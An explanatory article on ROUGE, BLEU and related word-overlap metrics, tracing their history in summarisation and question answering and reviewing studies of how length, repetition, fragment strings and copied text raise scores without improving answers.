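# Gaming ROUGE and Other Word-Overlap Metrics: How Scores Rise While Answers Do Not Improve

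## What do ROUGE and its relatives count, and how did they come to grade answers?

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of formulas for grading machine-written text without a human reader. Each formula counts the words, or runs of words, that the machine's text (the candidate) shares with a text a person wrote for the same purpose (the reference), and converts the count into a score between 0 and 1. Scores of this kind are called overlap metrics. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California published ROUGE in 2004 to score automatic summaries. BLEU, an older overlap metric, scores machine translations, and researchers later applied both to question answering.

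Overlap metrics take little computation and give the same result every time. But because they count the words a candidate shares with its reference, a score can rise without the answer becoming any more useful to the reader. A candidate may share more words because it has become more accurate, or only because it is longer, copies its source or happens to use the reference's phrasing.

### Why summarisation contests wanted an automatic score

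In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a yearly series of summarisation contests, the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). Human assessors graded the entries using a program that showed a human-written summary and a machine summary side by side. They took the human summary unit by unit, marked every part of the machine summary that shared content with the unit, and recorded whether the marked parts expressed all, most, some, hardly any or none of it. The coverage score was the share of units matched, weighted by these ratings, from 1 for "all" and 3/4 for "most" down to 0 for "none".

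Judging summaries by hand was slow, and the results were inconsistent. Lin and Hovy's *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* reported low agreement among the human judges of the 2001 contest. In 18% of the single-document data, the same judge had given the same pair of summaries more than one score. They cited that figure in a 2003 follow-up, *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, and complained that the field had no "common, convenient, and repeatable" way to compare systems during development.

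### BLEU and its two defences

Machine translation already had such a method, BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM had devised. BLEU compares a machine translation with one or more human translations by counting the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "published" is a 1-gram and "published in" is a 2-gram. BLEU mainly measures precision, the share of the machine translation's n-grams that also appear in the human translations.

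Plain precision can give a meaningless answer a perfect score. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the candidate is "the the the the the the the", every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting a word only as many times as it appears in the reference. "The" appears there twice, so the precision drops to 2/7. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

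Clipping leaves another hole. The candidate "the cat" has a precision of 2/2, although it omits most of the sentence. BLEU closes this one with a brevity penalty, a factor that multiplies the whole score. If the candidate has c words and the reference r, then

brevity penalty = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

For "the cat", c is 2 and r is 6, so the factor is e^(−2), or about 0.14. The full formula multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the clipped precisions for n-grams of one to four words:

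BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Papineni (2002) wrote in an abstract describing the metric that the penalty "prevents cheating", so BLEU's designers were thinking about manipulation from the start. But each defence stops only one trick, and neither measures whether the matching words are the ones that matter.

### From precision to recall

Lin and Hovy first ran IBM's BLEU scoring script unchanged on the DUC 2001 summaries. They ranked the entries by BLEU and by human coverage scores, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. For single-document summaries, the correlation was 0.66 with one reference and 0.82 with three. For multi-document summaries, it was 0.67 with one reference and 0.70 with three.

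That was promising, but the human assessors had checked recall, meaning how much of the reference the machine had covered, and BLEU did not measure this. So Lin and Hovy divided the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference instead of the number in the candidate. They also tested each n-gram length separately, and single words did best. With very common words such as "the" left out, single-word recall correlated with the human rankings at 0.88 to 0.99 across the tasks, compared with roughly 0.55 to 0.88 for a BLEU-like mixture of lengths one to four.

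The mixture failed because it lowered scores for harmless differences in wording. If the reference has "United States, Japan, and Taiwan" and the candidate has "United States, Taiwan, and Japan", no run of three content words matches, and a single zero in a geometric mean makes the whole score zero. The mixture also favoured "United States of America" over "United States" when the reference used the long form, though the short form is usually better in a summary. ROUGE's inventor had therefore shown in print, a year before the metric appeared under its own name, that phrasing alone could change this kind of score.

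Such choices also affected single-word counts. When Lin and Hovy included the common words, the correlation for 50-word summaries fell from 0.88 to 0.59.

These correlations were the original evidence for ROUGE, but they are not enough to justify its later uses. They compare rankings of 14 or 16 entries, each with a score averaged over many summaries. A metric can rank systems well on average and still misjudge many individual texts. The 2001 entrants also could not have tuned their systems to a score that did not yet exist, so the correlations only show how ROUGE behaves when nobody is optimizing for it.

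### The formulas

ROUGE-N is the overlap of n-grams between candidate and reference. In its original form it is a recall:

ROUGE-N recall = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

The matches are clipped, as in BLEU. Later users commonly report precision as well, which has the same numerator over the number of n-grams in the candidate, and combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

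F1 is high only if both parts are high. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Against the reference "The novel was published in 1813", the candidate "The novel was first published anonymously in 1813" contains all six reference words in order, so the sequence has length 6 despite the two intruders. Writing LCS for that length:

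recall R = LCS ÷ words in the reference

precision P = LCS ÷ words in the candidate

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

The weight β sets the balance between precision and recall. At β = 1 the formula is F1, and larger values favour recall. Two papers that report "ROUGE-L" may have used different values of β and so computed slightly different scores.

### A true answer that loses to a false one

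Suppose the reference answer to a question is "The novel was published in 1813", and 1813 is correct. One system answers "It came out in 1813", and another answers "The novel was published in 1831".

The reference has six words and five pairs of adjacent words ("the novel", "novel was", "was published", "published in" and "in 1813"). The true answer has five words, of which "in" and "1813" match. Of its four pairs ("it came", "came out", "out in" and "in 1813"), only the last matches. The false answer has six words, and all but the year match. Of its five pairs, only "in 1831" doesn't match.

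| Answer | Metric | Matches | In reference | In candidate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It came out in 1813" (true) | ROUGE-1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| | ROUGE-L | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| "The novel was published in 1831" (false) | ROUGE-1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
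| | ROUGE-L | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

BLEU is harsher still. The false answer has clipped precisions of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3 and no brevity penalty, which gives 0.76. The true answer has no matching run of three words, so its BLEU is 0. (In practice BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, which softens such zeros.)

This happens because ROUGE gives every word the same weight. Anyone who had read the question could supply five of the six reference words, and only the sixth, the year, answers it. If the first system reworded its reply as "The novel was published in 1813", its ROUGE-1 would rise from 0.36 to 1.00, though the reply would give the reader the same information. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent papers use a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5 to decide whether an answer is correct. That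 cut-off would accept the answer with the false date and reject the one with the true date.

### From summaries to answers

The summarisation contests adopted ROUGE quickly. Angheluta, Mitra and colleagues at K.U. Leuven in Belgium, who entered the 2004 round, noted that people had judged all the earlier rounds and that ROUGE was now suggested as a replacement. According to NIST's *DUC 2004*, four of the five tasks used only ROUGE. In the fifth, which was built around a question of the form "Who is X?", assessors still read the summaries and judged how well they responded to the question.

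The 2004 rules also cut off summaries at a fixed length, 75 bytes for very short summaries and 665 bytes for short ones. NIST's stated reason was that real applications have limited space. Recall does not penalize extra words, so without the limit entrants could also have raised their scores by writing more. The limit was part of the contest rules rather than the ROUGE formula, so anyone who later used ROUGE recall without a length limit lost that protection.

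By 2007 the main contest task had become a kind of question answering. Systems received a topic with one or more questions and 25 news articles, and had to write an answer of up to 250 words. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes this as modelling "real-world complex question answering". It specifies ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4, a variant that also counts pairs of words with a few other words between them. For each topic, four assessors each wrote a reference summary, and people still rated every entry for responsiveness.

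Word-overlap metrics also came to grade answers through research on question answering itself. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) traces this history to the factual-question contests of 1999 and 2000, where human judges marked each answer right or wrong. In 2000 Breck and colleagues proposed an automatic substitute, the share of the correct answer's words that the system's answer contains. Large test sets then made automatic scoring nearly unavoidable. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, used exact match and a word-level F1 that is nearly the same as ROUGE-1 F1. MS MARCO and the Chinese set DuReader used ROUGE-L and BLEU, with ROUGE-L as the main criterion for ranking systems.

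An overlap metric was a sensible choice for MS MARCO, whose questions are real queries to the Bing search engine and whose answers were written by people in their own words. *S-Net* (2017), an early system for the task, explains that the answers need not be passages copied from a web page. An exact-match test would therefore reject too many good answers, whereas an overlap metric gives partial credit. The designers did see some of its limits. *MS MARCO* (2016) describes accuracy and precision-recall measures for numeric answers, reserves ROUGE-L for long textual ones, and calls for several references per question to capture different phrasings. The 1813 example follows neither precaution, because ROUGE is used on an answer that depends on a number and there is only one reference.

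Yang and colleagues tested how well ROUGE-L grades answers, using 2,500 answers that five systems had given to 500 DuReader questions. Two people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.89. ROUGE-L correlated with the average of the two ratings at 0.50, and BLEU at 0.45. When Yang and colleagues compared scores over batches of 30 questions instead of single answers, ROUGE-L's correlation rose to 0.76. Much of the metric's agreement with people therefore comes from averaging, which is not possible when the score is used to judge whether one particular answer is right.

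Their examples show how ROUGE can misjudge a single answer. "The radiation of wireless routers has an impact on people" and the same sentence with "no" in place of "an" share nine of their ten words, so they score 0.90 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L despite making opposite claims. In another example, the question is how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China, and the reference gives ten years. One candidate answer is that Qin unified China in 221 BC after a war "which lasted ten years". Deleting those last four words removes the answer but raises ROUGE-L from 0.45 to 0.53, by Yang and colleagues' count.

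Two newer kinds of score can credit an answer that is worded differently from the reference, though both have faults of their own. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, which a language model computes, so "came out" can earn credit against "published". An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question and the answer, usually with the reference, and grades the answer as correct or incorrect.

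### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to. Rewording "It came out in 1813" as the reference's exact sentence is gaming if the score is meant to measure correctness, but not if it is meant to measure whether a system can follow a house style.

In the most obvious form of gaming, someone who knows the formula deliberately edits the output to raise its score, as with the seven repetitions of "the". BLEU's defences are designed to stop this kind of attack.

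Drift can happen without anyone trying to cheat the metric. A team keeps whichever version of its system scores higher, or trains the system on the score directly, and over many rounds the system picks up habits that raise the score. Yang and colleagues thought this was already happening in 2018. They wrote that, with overlap as the objective, reading-comprehension models "focus more on text matching to references". *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly suggests that developers may have "inadvertently optimized" hallucination detectors for ROUGE. These detectors estimate how likely a model's answer is to be false. Drift is harder to establish than an attack, because a high score doesn't show whether the answers improved or their wording just matched the references more closely.

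Researchers also manipulate scores to find out what a metric responds to, changing one feature of the text and holding the rest fixed. *The Illusion of Progress*, for instance, duplicated sentences in model answers, which made the text longer without changing its facts. Nobody would want to publish answers that repeat themselves four times, but an experiment like this can prove that a metric is open to manipulation. It cannot show how often people take advantage of that.

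The repetition test also involves two scores that are easy to confuse. The detectors' AUROC rose, but the answers' own ROUGE scores did not. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, and the test used ROUGE to label the answers right or wrong. Padding a short factual answer lowers its precision, which tends to lower its ROUGE F1 even as the detector's AUROC rises.

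## How do length and repetition change the score?

Adding text to the end of an answer cannot lower its recall, because the reference does not change and all existing matches remain. This also holds for ROUGE-L recall, since any sequence that the shorter text shares with the reference is still present in the longer one. On ROUGE-1 recall, a program that returned a whole news article would score at least as well as any summary built from the article's own sentences.

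Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, scored entries from the 2001 summarisation contest. Entrants had summarised the same sets of articles at 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and every length was scored against the same 50-word references. Longer summaries usually had higher ROUGE-1 recall, although one entrant's 400-word summaries scored below the 200-word summaries of the other systems plotted. Shapira and colleagues interpreted the rise as added coverage, and suggested that a developer could use its slope to decide how long a system's summaries should be. But Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found that recall also rose with length when a program picked sentences at random from the article.

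Recall works much better when every system writes the same amount. When Shapira and colleagues compared the 2001 entrants at one length at a time, ROUGE-1 recall correlated with human scores at 0.87 on average against the 50-word references and 0.86 against references of matching length. So a short reference can be used to rank long summaries fairly well if they are all the same length. Recall-only scoring therefore needs a length limit like the one in the 2004 contest. *SummAE* (2019), for example, reports only recall for its one-sentence summaries and cuts each one off at 20 words so that wordier models gain no advantage.

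Fixed lengths went out of use around 2015, when neural summarisers began to produce summaries of varying length. Sun and colleagues report that Nallapati and colleagues proposed replacing recall with F1 in 2016 because it "can penalize longer summaries", and that the rest of the field followed without further discussion. However, F1 penalizes length only under a condition that long texts often don't meet.

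### When extra words raise F1

Take ROUGE-1 with one reference. Let the candidate have m words and the reference n, and let c be the number of matches. Precision is then c/m and recall is c/n, and putting these into the F1 formula gives

F = 2c ÷ (m + n)

Now add a words to the candidate, and suppose they bring g new matches:

new F = 2(c + g) ÷ (m + n + a)

The new score is higher than the old one if (c + g)(m + n) is greater than c(m + n + a). Cancelling c(m + n) from both sides leaves g(m + n) > ca, or

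g/a > c ÷ (m + n) = F/2

Padding raises the score whenever the share of added words that match the reference is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.24, more than 12% of the added words must match.

Suppose the candidate and the reference each have 100 words and share 24, which gives an F score of 0.24. If someone adds 50 words to the candidate and 10 of them match, the score rises to 68/250, or 0.27, even though the other 40 match nothing in the reference. If only 5 match, it falls to 58/250, or 0.23. Added text raises the score when the fraction of its words that match is more than half the current score, because each match adds two to the numerator and each added word adds one to the denominator. Since F cannot exceed 1, added text always raises the score if more than half of its words match.

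The same threshold exists outside language processing. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) studied programs that decide which items to flag, such as which subject labels fit a medical article. They proved that a program with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by flagging every item whose chance of being right is at least half the best F1 it can reach, and that a program that cannot tell the items apart does best by flagging all of them.

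If a fixed share p of a system's words match the reference, however much it writes, its F1 score is 2pm ÷ (m + n), where m is the number of words it writes and n is the number in the reference. This score rises with m for any p above zero, so the system can score higher by writing more, without choosing its words any better. In practice the gain eventually stops, because clipping allows each word of the reference to match only once, so the match rate falls as the text grows.

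The rule also applies to ROUGE-L when precision and recall have equal weight, with c as the length of the longest common subsequence and g as its growth. With several references, the rule is only a guide, because scorers often keep the best score over all of them. Padding that passes the test against the best-matching reference still raises the score, but padding that fails it may also do so by bringing the text closer to another reference.

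### Why long answers gain and short ones lose

The effect of extra words on the score depends heavily on the reference. The table below scores three true answers about the novel from 1813, first against a full sentence and then against the year alone.

| Answer | ROUGE-1 F1 against "The novel was published in 1813" | ROUGE-1 F1 against "1813" |
|---|---|---|
| "1813" | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| "It came out in 1813" | 0.36 | 0.33 |
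| "It came out in 1813, when the novel was published" | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Given the question, the last answer adds no information to the second. When the reference is the full sentence, four of the last answer's five extra words match, far above the 18% needed to raise the score, and the score doubles. When the reference is only the year, the extra words have nothing left to match, so each one lowers the score.

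With a paragraph-length reference, an answer leaves many words unmatched, including words such as "the", "of" and "because" that almost any English paragraph contains. Added text can match some of these. Scores for long answers also tend to be low, since two people can answer an open question well in quite different words, and when the score is low, a smaller share of the added words has to match to raise it. By contrast, a good short factual answer may already match the whole reference, and adding an explanation that a reader would welcome then lowers its precision.

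*Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) gives an example of the penalty on very short texts. Two language models wrote summaries of a few words, with the length controlled by worked examples of that length in the prompt. With five-word examples, GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.1 on ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Its score rose to 75.5 with ten-word examples, then fell to 71.4 at fifteen words and 67.7 at twenty. Llama 2's score also peaked at ten words. At a score of 75.5, extra words have to match about 38% of the time to raise the score, and the words added beyond ten evidently matched less often than that.

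### What length did to summarisation scores

News summaries fall between these cases. Sun and colleagues measured how F1 changes with length on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with one reference summary each. They tested three simple methods that copy sentences from the article: taking the opening sentences, taking random ones, and TextRank, which picks the sentences most closely connected to the rest of the text. They ran each method at lengths from 50 to 300 words in steps of 20. They also tested a neural summariser whose output length they could restrict.

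For all four, F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually, with no gain from adding words beyond 100. This fits the padding rule, since early additions can match many reference words that are still unmatched, and later ones can match fewer. But the 16 systems that Sun and colleagues tested, most of them neural, wrote summaries averaging between 43 and 85 words. All of them were on the rising part of the curve, where longer summaries get higher F1 scores.

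Random selection scored a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85, a gain of five points on the 100-point scale from length alone. The best and worst of the 16 systems were only about ten points apart. This length effect can make compression look harmful. An extractive summariser scored 0.409 with 82-word summaries, and a version that compressed the chosen sentences to 43 words scored 0.362. Random selection loses just as much when its summaries shrink from 82 words to 43, so the lower F1 doesn't show that compression did harm. Sun and colleagues therefore propose correcting scores for length.

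A longer summary can hold more information, so not all of this gain is gaming. Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries made from an article's opening sentences on a scale of 1 to 7. As the average length rose from 38 to about 93 words, the informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22, while verbosity ratings showed no clear trend. The test was small, but it means that a correlation between length and ROUGE does not by itself prove that the metric is at fault.

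In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tried to separate the two explanations. They used three neural models to summarize news articles, WikiHow instructions and Reddit posts, and scored the summaries with 14 metrics. They grouped the summaries by source and reference length to keep these from distorting the comparison. Then they randomly shuffled the summaries so that the metrics compared them with references for other texts. A shuffled summary is useless at any length, so any remaining benefit from length must come from the metric.

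Guo and Vosoughi fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from the three lengths. The table gives the predicted change, in points out of 100, when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length. The first figure in each cell is for summaries paired with their own references, and the second is for summaries paired with shuffled references.

| Metric | News | WikiHow | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
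| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 / 0.46 | 1.43 / 0.86 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 1.10 / 0.44 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 / 0.18 | 1.17 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| BLEU | 0.39 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

For ROUGE-1, at least 60% of the length effect remains when the summaries are shuffled so that each is about the wrong text. For ROUGE-2, nearly all of it disappears on news, presumably because unrelated texts share many single words but few two-word sequences. These are predictions from observed summaries, and Guo and Vosoughi did not lengthen individual texts to check them. They also acknowledge that factors they did not measure may affect the scores. Still, the shuffled results are hard to explain unless length itself raises ROUGE-1.

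*Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) examines which words ROUGE matches between a summary and its reference, and concludes that the scores largely cannot be read as a measure of shared information. If many matches carry no information, adding text to a summary can produce more matches without adding information.

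There is some evidence that developers have adjusted their systems to take advantage of this. Many summarisers choose their wording by beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and continues the most promising ones, and developers can set it to favour longer output. *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that on three collections beam search had to lengthen its summaries to get higher ROUGE scores, which made them "more bloated". The summaries averaged 82 tokens (words or parts of words) on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 68 for the references, and 37 on Reddit posts, compared with 26. However, the paper was promoting a rival method, and on most of its other collections beam search produced summaries shorter than the references.

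### Repeating the same text

Repetition is the purest form of padding, since it adds length without adding content. If an answer appears k times and the later copies bring no new matches, its score is

F = 2c ÷ (km + n)

which falls as k grows. The answer "The novel was published in 1813" scores 1.00 against an identical reference. Two copies score 0.67, three score 0.50 and four score 0.40. A perfect answer repeated four times would therefore fail a cut-off of 0.5, which matters for the experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* that repeated sentences in answers graded by ROUGE.

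Later copies sometimes bring new matches. If the reference contains "the" six times and the answer contains it once, a second copy of the answer earns credit for a second "the". Repetition can also add matches under ROUGE-L, which depends on word order. Against the reference "Austen wrote", the candidate "wrote Austen" has both words in the wrong order, so the longest common sequence is one word and the score is 0.50. Doubling the candidate to "wrote Austen wrote Austen" puts an "Austen" before a "wrote", so the sequence grows to two words and the score rises to 4/6, or 0.67. This is consistent with the padding rule, since the two added words brought one new match, a rate of 50% against a threshold of 25%. A third copy adds no new matches and lowers the score to 0.50.

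The formula also holds only if the software counts every word, and some programs don't. The ROUGE-N code in PaddleNLP, an open-source language-processing library, stores n-grams as a set, so a word that occurs ten times counts once. The documentation for a Python ROUGE package by the developer pltrdy includes an example with a similar quirk. The candidate has 44 words, 36 of them different, and its ROUGE-L precision of 0.528 is 19/36 rather than 19/44. When repeated words are left out of the count like this, repeating an answer lowers its score little or not at all.

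Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested length and repetition together on real answers. They had built a system for ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where a good answer takes a paragraph or more. Their system led the public ranking, and they suspected that long answers were part of the reason. They cut every answer down to its opening fraction and scored it with ROUGE-L, then repeated the shortened text to the original length and scored it again.

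| Share of the answer kept | Average length in tokens | ROUGE-L, cut short | ROUGE-L, repeated to full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The first tenth of an answer, about one sentence, got 71% of the full score. The second half added only one point. Repeating the first tenth ten times gained 0.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the full answer of the same length. Krishna and colleagues conclude that length helps but repetition alone is not enough. Most of the benefit came from new words, which need not mean new information. The researchers note that their system's answers tend to become repetitive towards the end, and people who compared them with human answers said that one of the two often drifted off topic.

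Surprisingly, repetition raised the score. By the formula above, ten copies of an 18-word text that scores 17.4 should score only about 7 against a single 100-word reference. Either the later copies must have produced new matches, or the scoring did not count their full length. Recurring words and word order could partly explain the higher score. So could the number of references, since an ELI5 question has 12 on average and only the best match counts, so a longer text could match a longer reference. Software that counts only distinct words would also avoid penalizing the added length.

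Krishna and colleagues also had evidence that length affected the ranking. They had first trained their model on whole books, which encourages long and fluent output, and its answers averaged 187 words. Sample answers from a public demonstration of BART, the kind of model several competitors used, averaged 59 words. When they retrained their system for a dialogue task with single-sentence replies, it scored lower on ROUGE-L than the competitors it had beaten on ELI5.

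## How high can nonsense and copied text score?

Other researchers have replaced the real answer entirely, rather than adding words to it as padding does. They used strings of common word pairs, sentence fragments or the question itself, and compared the scores with those of working systems and human writers.

### Chaining common word pairs

Jonas Sjöbergh (2007), in *Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool*, built a summariser that chains together the most frequent pairs of consecutive words in the source, without trying to write sentences. Each word in the chain is one that often follows the previous word in the source.

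Such a chain can score well. Suppose an article contains the sentences "The head of the police met the minister of the interior" and "The head of the union criticised the minister of the interior". Six word pairs occur more than once, and together they form "the head of the minister of the interior". If the reference summary is the second sentence, all eight words and all seven word pairs in the chain match it. The chain gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.84 and a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.82, although it leaves out both the union and the criticism. The accurate summary "A union leader attacked the interior minister" gets 0.44 and 0.13.

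The words that convey the news, "union" and "criticised", each appear only once in the article, so they form no frequent word pair and never enter the chain.

### Guessing the reference's words

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, tried to game the F1 version of ROUGE with a two-step method. Only the first step involves learning.

In the first step, a neural network reads a news article and predicts, for each word, whether the reference summary will contain it zero times, once or twice. Mu and Lim trained the network on about 287,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and their reference summaries. The task is feasible because about three-quarters of the words in a reference also occur in the article. The network's predictions give a bag of words, which is an unordered list of words and their counts.

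The second step turns the bag into text by a simple rule:

1. Mark every word in the article that is still in the bag.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of marked words.
3. If the run is shorter than a set minimum, stop. Otherwise add it to the output and take its words out of the bag.
4. Repeat until the bag is empty.

The output is a string of fragments, longest first. For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, it opened with a nearly complete sentence from the article and ended with "three in the. the Ashes and he s." This text scored 56.8 on ROUGE-1, while a fluent summary of the same article by SimCLS, the strongest real summariser in Mu and Lim's comparison, scored 55.5.

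The table gives average scores over the 11,490 test articles, with three of the real systems for comparison.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| Fragments of at least three words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 |
| Fragments of at least two words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 |

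With a three-word minimum, the fragments tied with SimCLS on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. With a two-word minimum, they led by 1.5 points on ROUGE-1 and 1.8 on ROUGE-L. For comparison, the best real system gained about seven points on ROUGE-1 between 2017 and 2021. In the main comparison, the two-word version also came second on METEOR, with 40.6 to the leader's 41.2. METEOR is an overlap metric that gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word. Mu and Lim also put a string of meaningless symbols in front of the fragments, which had no effect on ROUGE but gave the text a competitive BERTScore.

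The attack needed little computing power. Training took less than 14 hours on a single older-model graphics processor, and producing all the test outputs took about 20 minutes.

However, these outputs still convey some of the article's content. Deciding which words of an article belong in its summary is a large part of summarising, and the network learned to do it from very many examples. Someone who read the Pietersen fragments would learn that a former teammate thinks Pietersen is running out of time to save his England career, which is the main point of the story. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that readability has little effect on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but weaker evidence that these metrics are poor measures of which information a summary contains.

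### Why ROUGE-2 held up better

The fragments scored lower than SimCLS on ROUGE-2 because of the joins between them. Word pairs inside a fragment come straight from the article, and references often reuse the article's phrases, so those pairs have a fair chance of matching. A join puts together two words that weren't adjacent in the article, and such pairs rarely occur in a reference. In the Pietersen text, for example, "for Surrey in The" is followed by "Former England star", which creates the pair "the former".

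Shorter fragments mean more joins. Each added fragment brings as many new pairs as it has words, and one of those pairs is a join. Joins therefore make up a third of the pairs when fragments have three words, and half when they have two. This explains why, in the last two rows of the table, lowering the minimum raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but reduced ROUGE-2 by about half a point.

By the padding rule, adding text to the three-word version raises ROUGE-1 only if roughly 23% of the added words match, and ROUGE-2 only if roughly 10% of the added word pairs match. The added words evidently met the first threshold, but the added pairs fell short of the second, even though it is lower. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so the joins between fragments don't lower it as long as the fragments come in the right order.

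Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, tested whether changing word order lowers ROUGE scores. They took machine summaries of British companies' annual reports, swapped neighbouring words at regular intervals, and checked whether each original scored higher than its damaged copy. The original always scored higher on ROUGE-2, and did so 97.8% of the time on ROUGE-L. It never scored higher on ROUGE-1, because swapping words leaves the word counts unchanged. Deleting words also failed to lower the ROUGE-1 score in 17% of cases. This was an easy test because it compared each summary with a damaged copy of itself. In practice, a metric has to compare clumsy text with good text that uses different words.

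ROUGE-2 is also only relatively resistant to gaming. In a longer comparison by Mu and Lim, which included 32 published summarisers, the two-word version scored higher on ROUGE-2 than 20 of them, and the three-word version scored higher than 24. The invented chain about the minister scored nearly the same on ROUGE-2 as on ROUGE-1 because it consisted of word pairs that the reference also used. An attacker who trained a network to predict word pairs instead of single words could presumably score higher on ROUGE-2.

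### Copying the question, or someone else's answer

Krishna and colleagues found that copying also works in question answering, where the question gives a system much less text to copy than an article gives a summariser. Besides building the system that led the ELI5 ranking, they tested two baselines that make no attempt to answer. One repeats the question five times, and the other returns a random answer from the training data, written for a different question. They entered both in the public ranking under the name "Metrics Test".

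They compared these baselines with real systems, including RAG and BART + DPR, which look up Wikipedia passages before writing an answer. They also scored human answers against other people's answers to the same question, but only for the validation questions, because the organisers keep the test answers hidden.

| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
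| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |
| Human answer closest to another one | 26.2 | – |

On the validation questions, the repeated question beat both RAG and BART + DPR. On the test questions, the repeated question and the random answer both beat RAG but not BART + DPR. Which of these two baselines scores higher depends on the metric, and by word-level F1 the random answer did better on both sets.

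Copying the question matches words in a good answer because the question usually names the things that answer has to mention. A random answer lacks those words, but it is long, uses the same common words as any other answer, and is written in the forum's conversational style. In one example about shielding electronics from solar flares, a random answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4, while a human answer that explained how to seal a metal container scored 18.6.

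More worryingly, Krishna and colleagues' system scored three points higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human answers. But when volunteers compared the two and judged which answered the question better, they favoured the human answer in 68% of judgements and the system's in 14%, with the rest ties.

The human score of 21.2 is probably too low, for two reasons. Reddit users can read the existing replies before writing their own and may try to say something different, which reduces the overlap. A human answer is also scored against one fewer reference, because it cannot be compared with itself. But even the closest match between two human answers averaged only 26.2, ten points above a random answer. A two-point lead of one system over another is a fifth of that gap.

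Krishna and colleagues also tried copying answers to similar questions. For each validation question, they found the seven most similar training questions and returned the longest answer to any of them. This scored 21.1, about the same as the longest human answer. However, some of the copied answers may have been good. In a sample of 300 validation questions, 81% had at least one close paraphrase in the training data. The high score may therefore reflect a flaw in the dataset rather than in ROUGE-L.

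ELI5 questions are unusually open, and the problem may be smaller elsewhere. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from seven language models and asked people to rate them for correctness and informativeness. The overall correlation between ROUGE-L and the human ratings was −0.08 on 200 open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, which made the score useless as a guide to quality, but 0.56 on 50 factual questions about recent Wikipedia pages. Good replies have to share some words when a question has one right answer, whereas an open question such as "What causes traffic?", from ELI5, has many good answers that may share very few.

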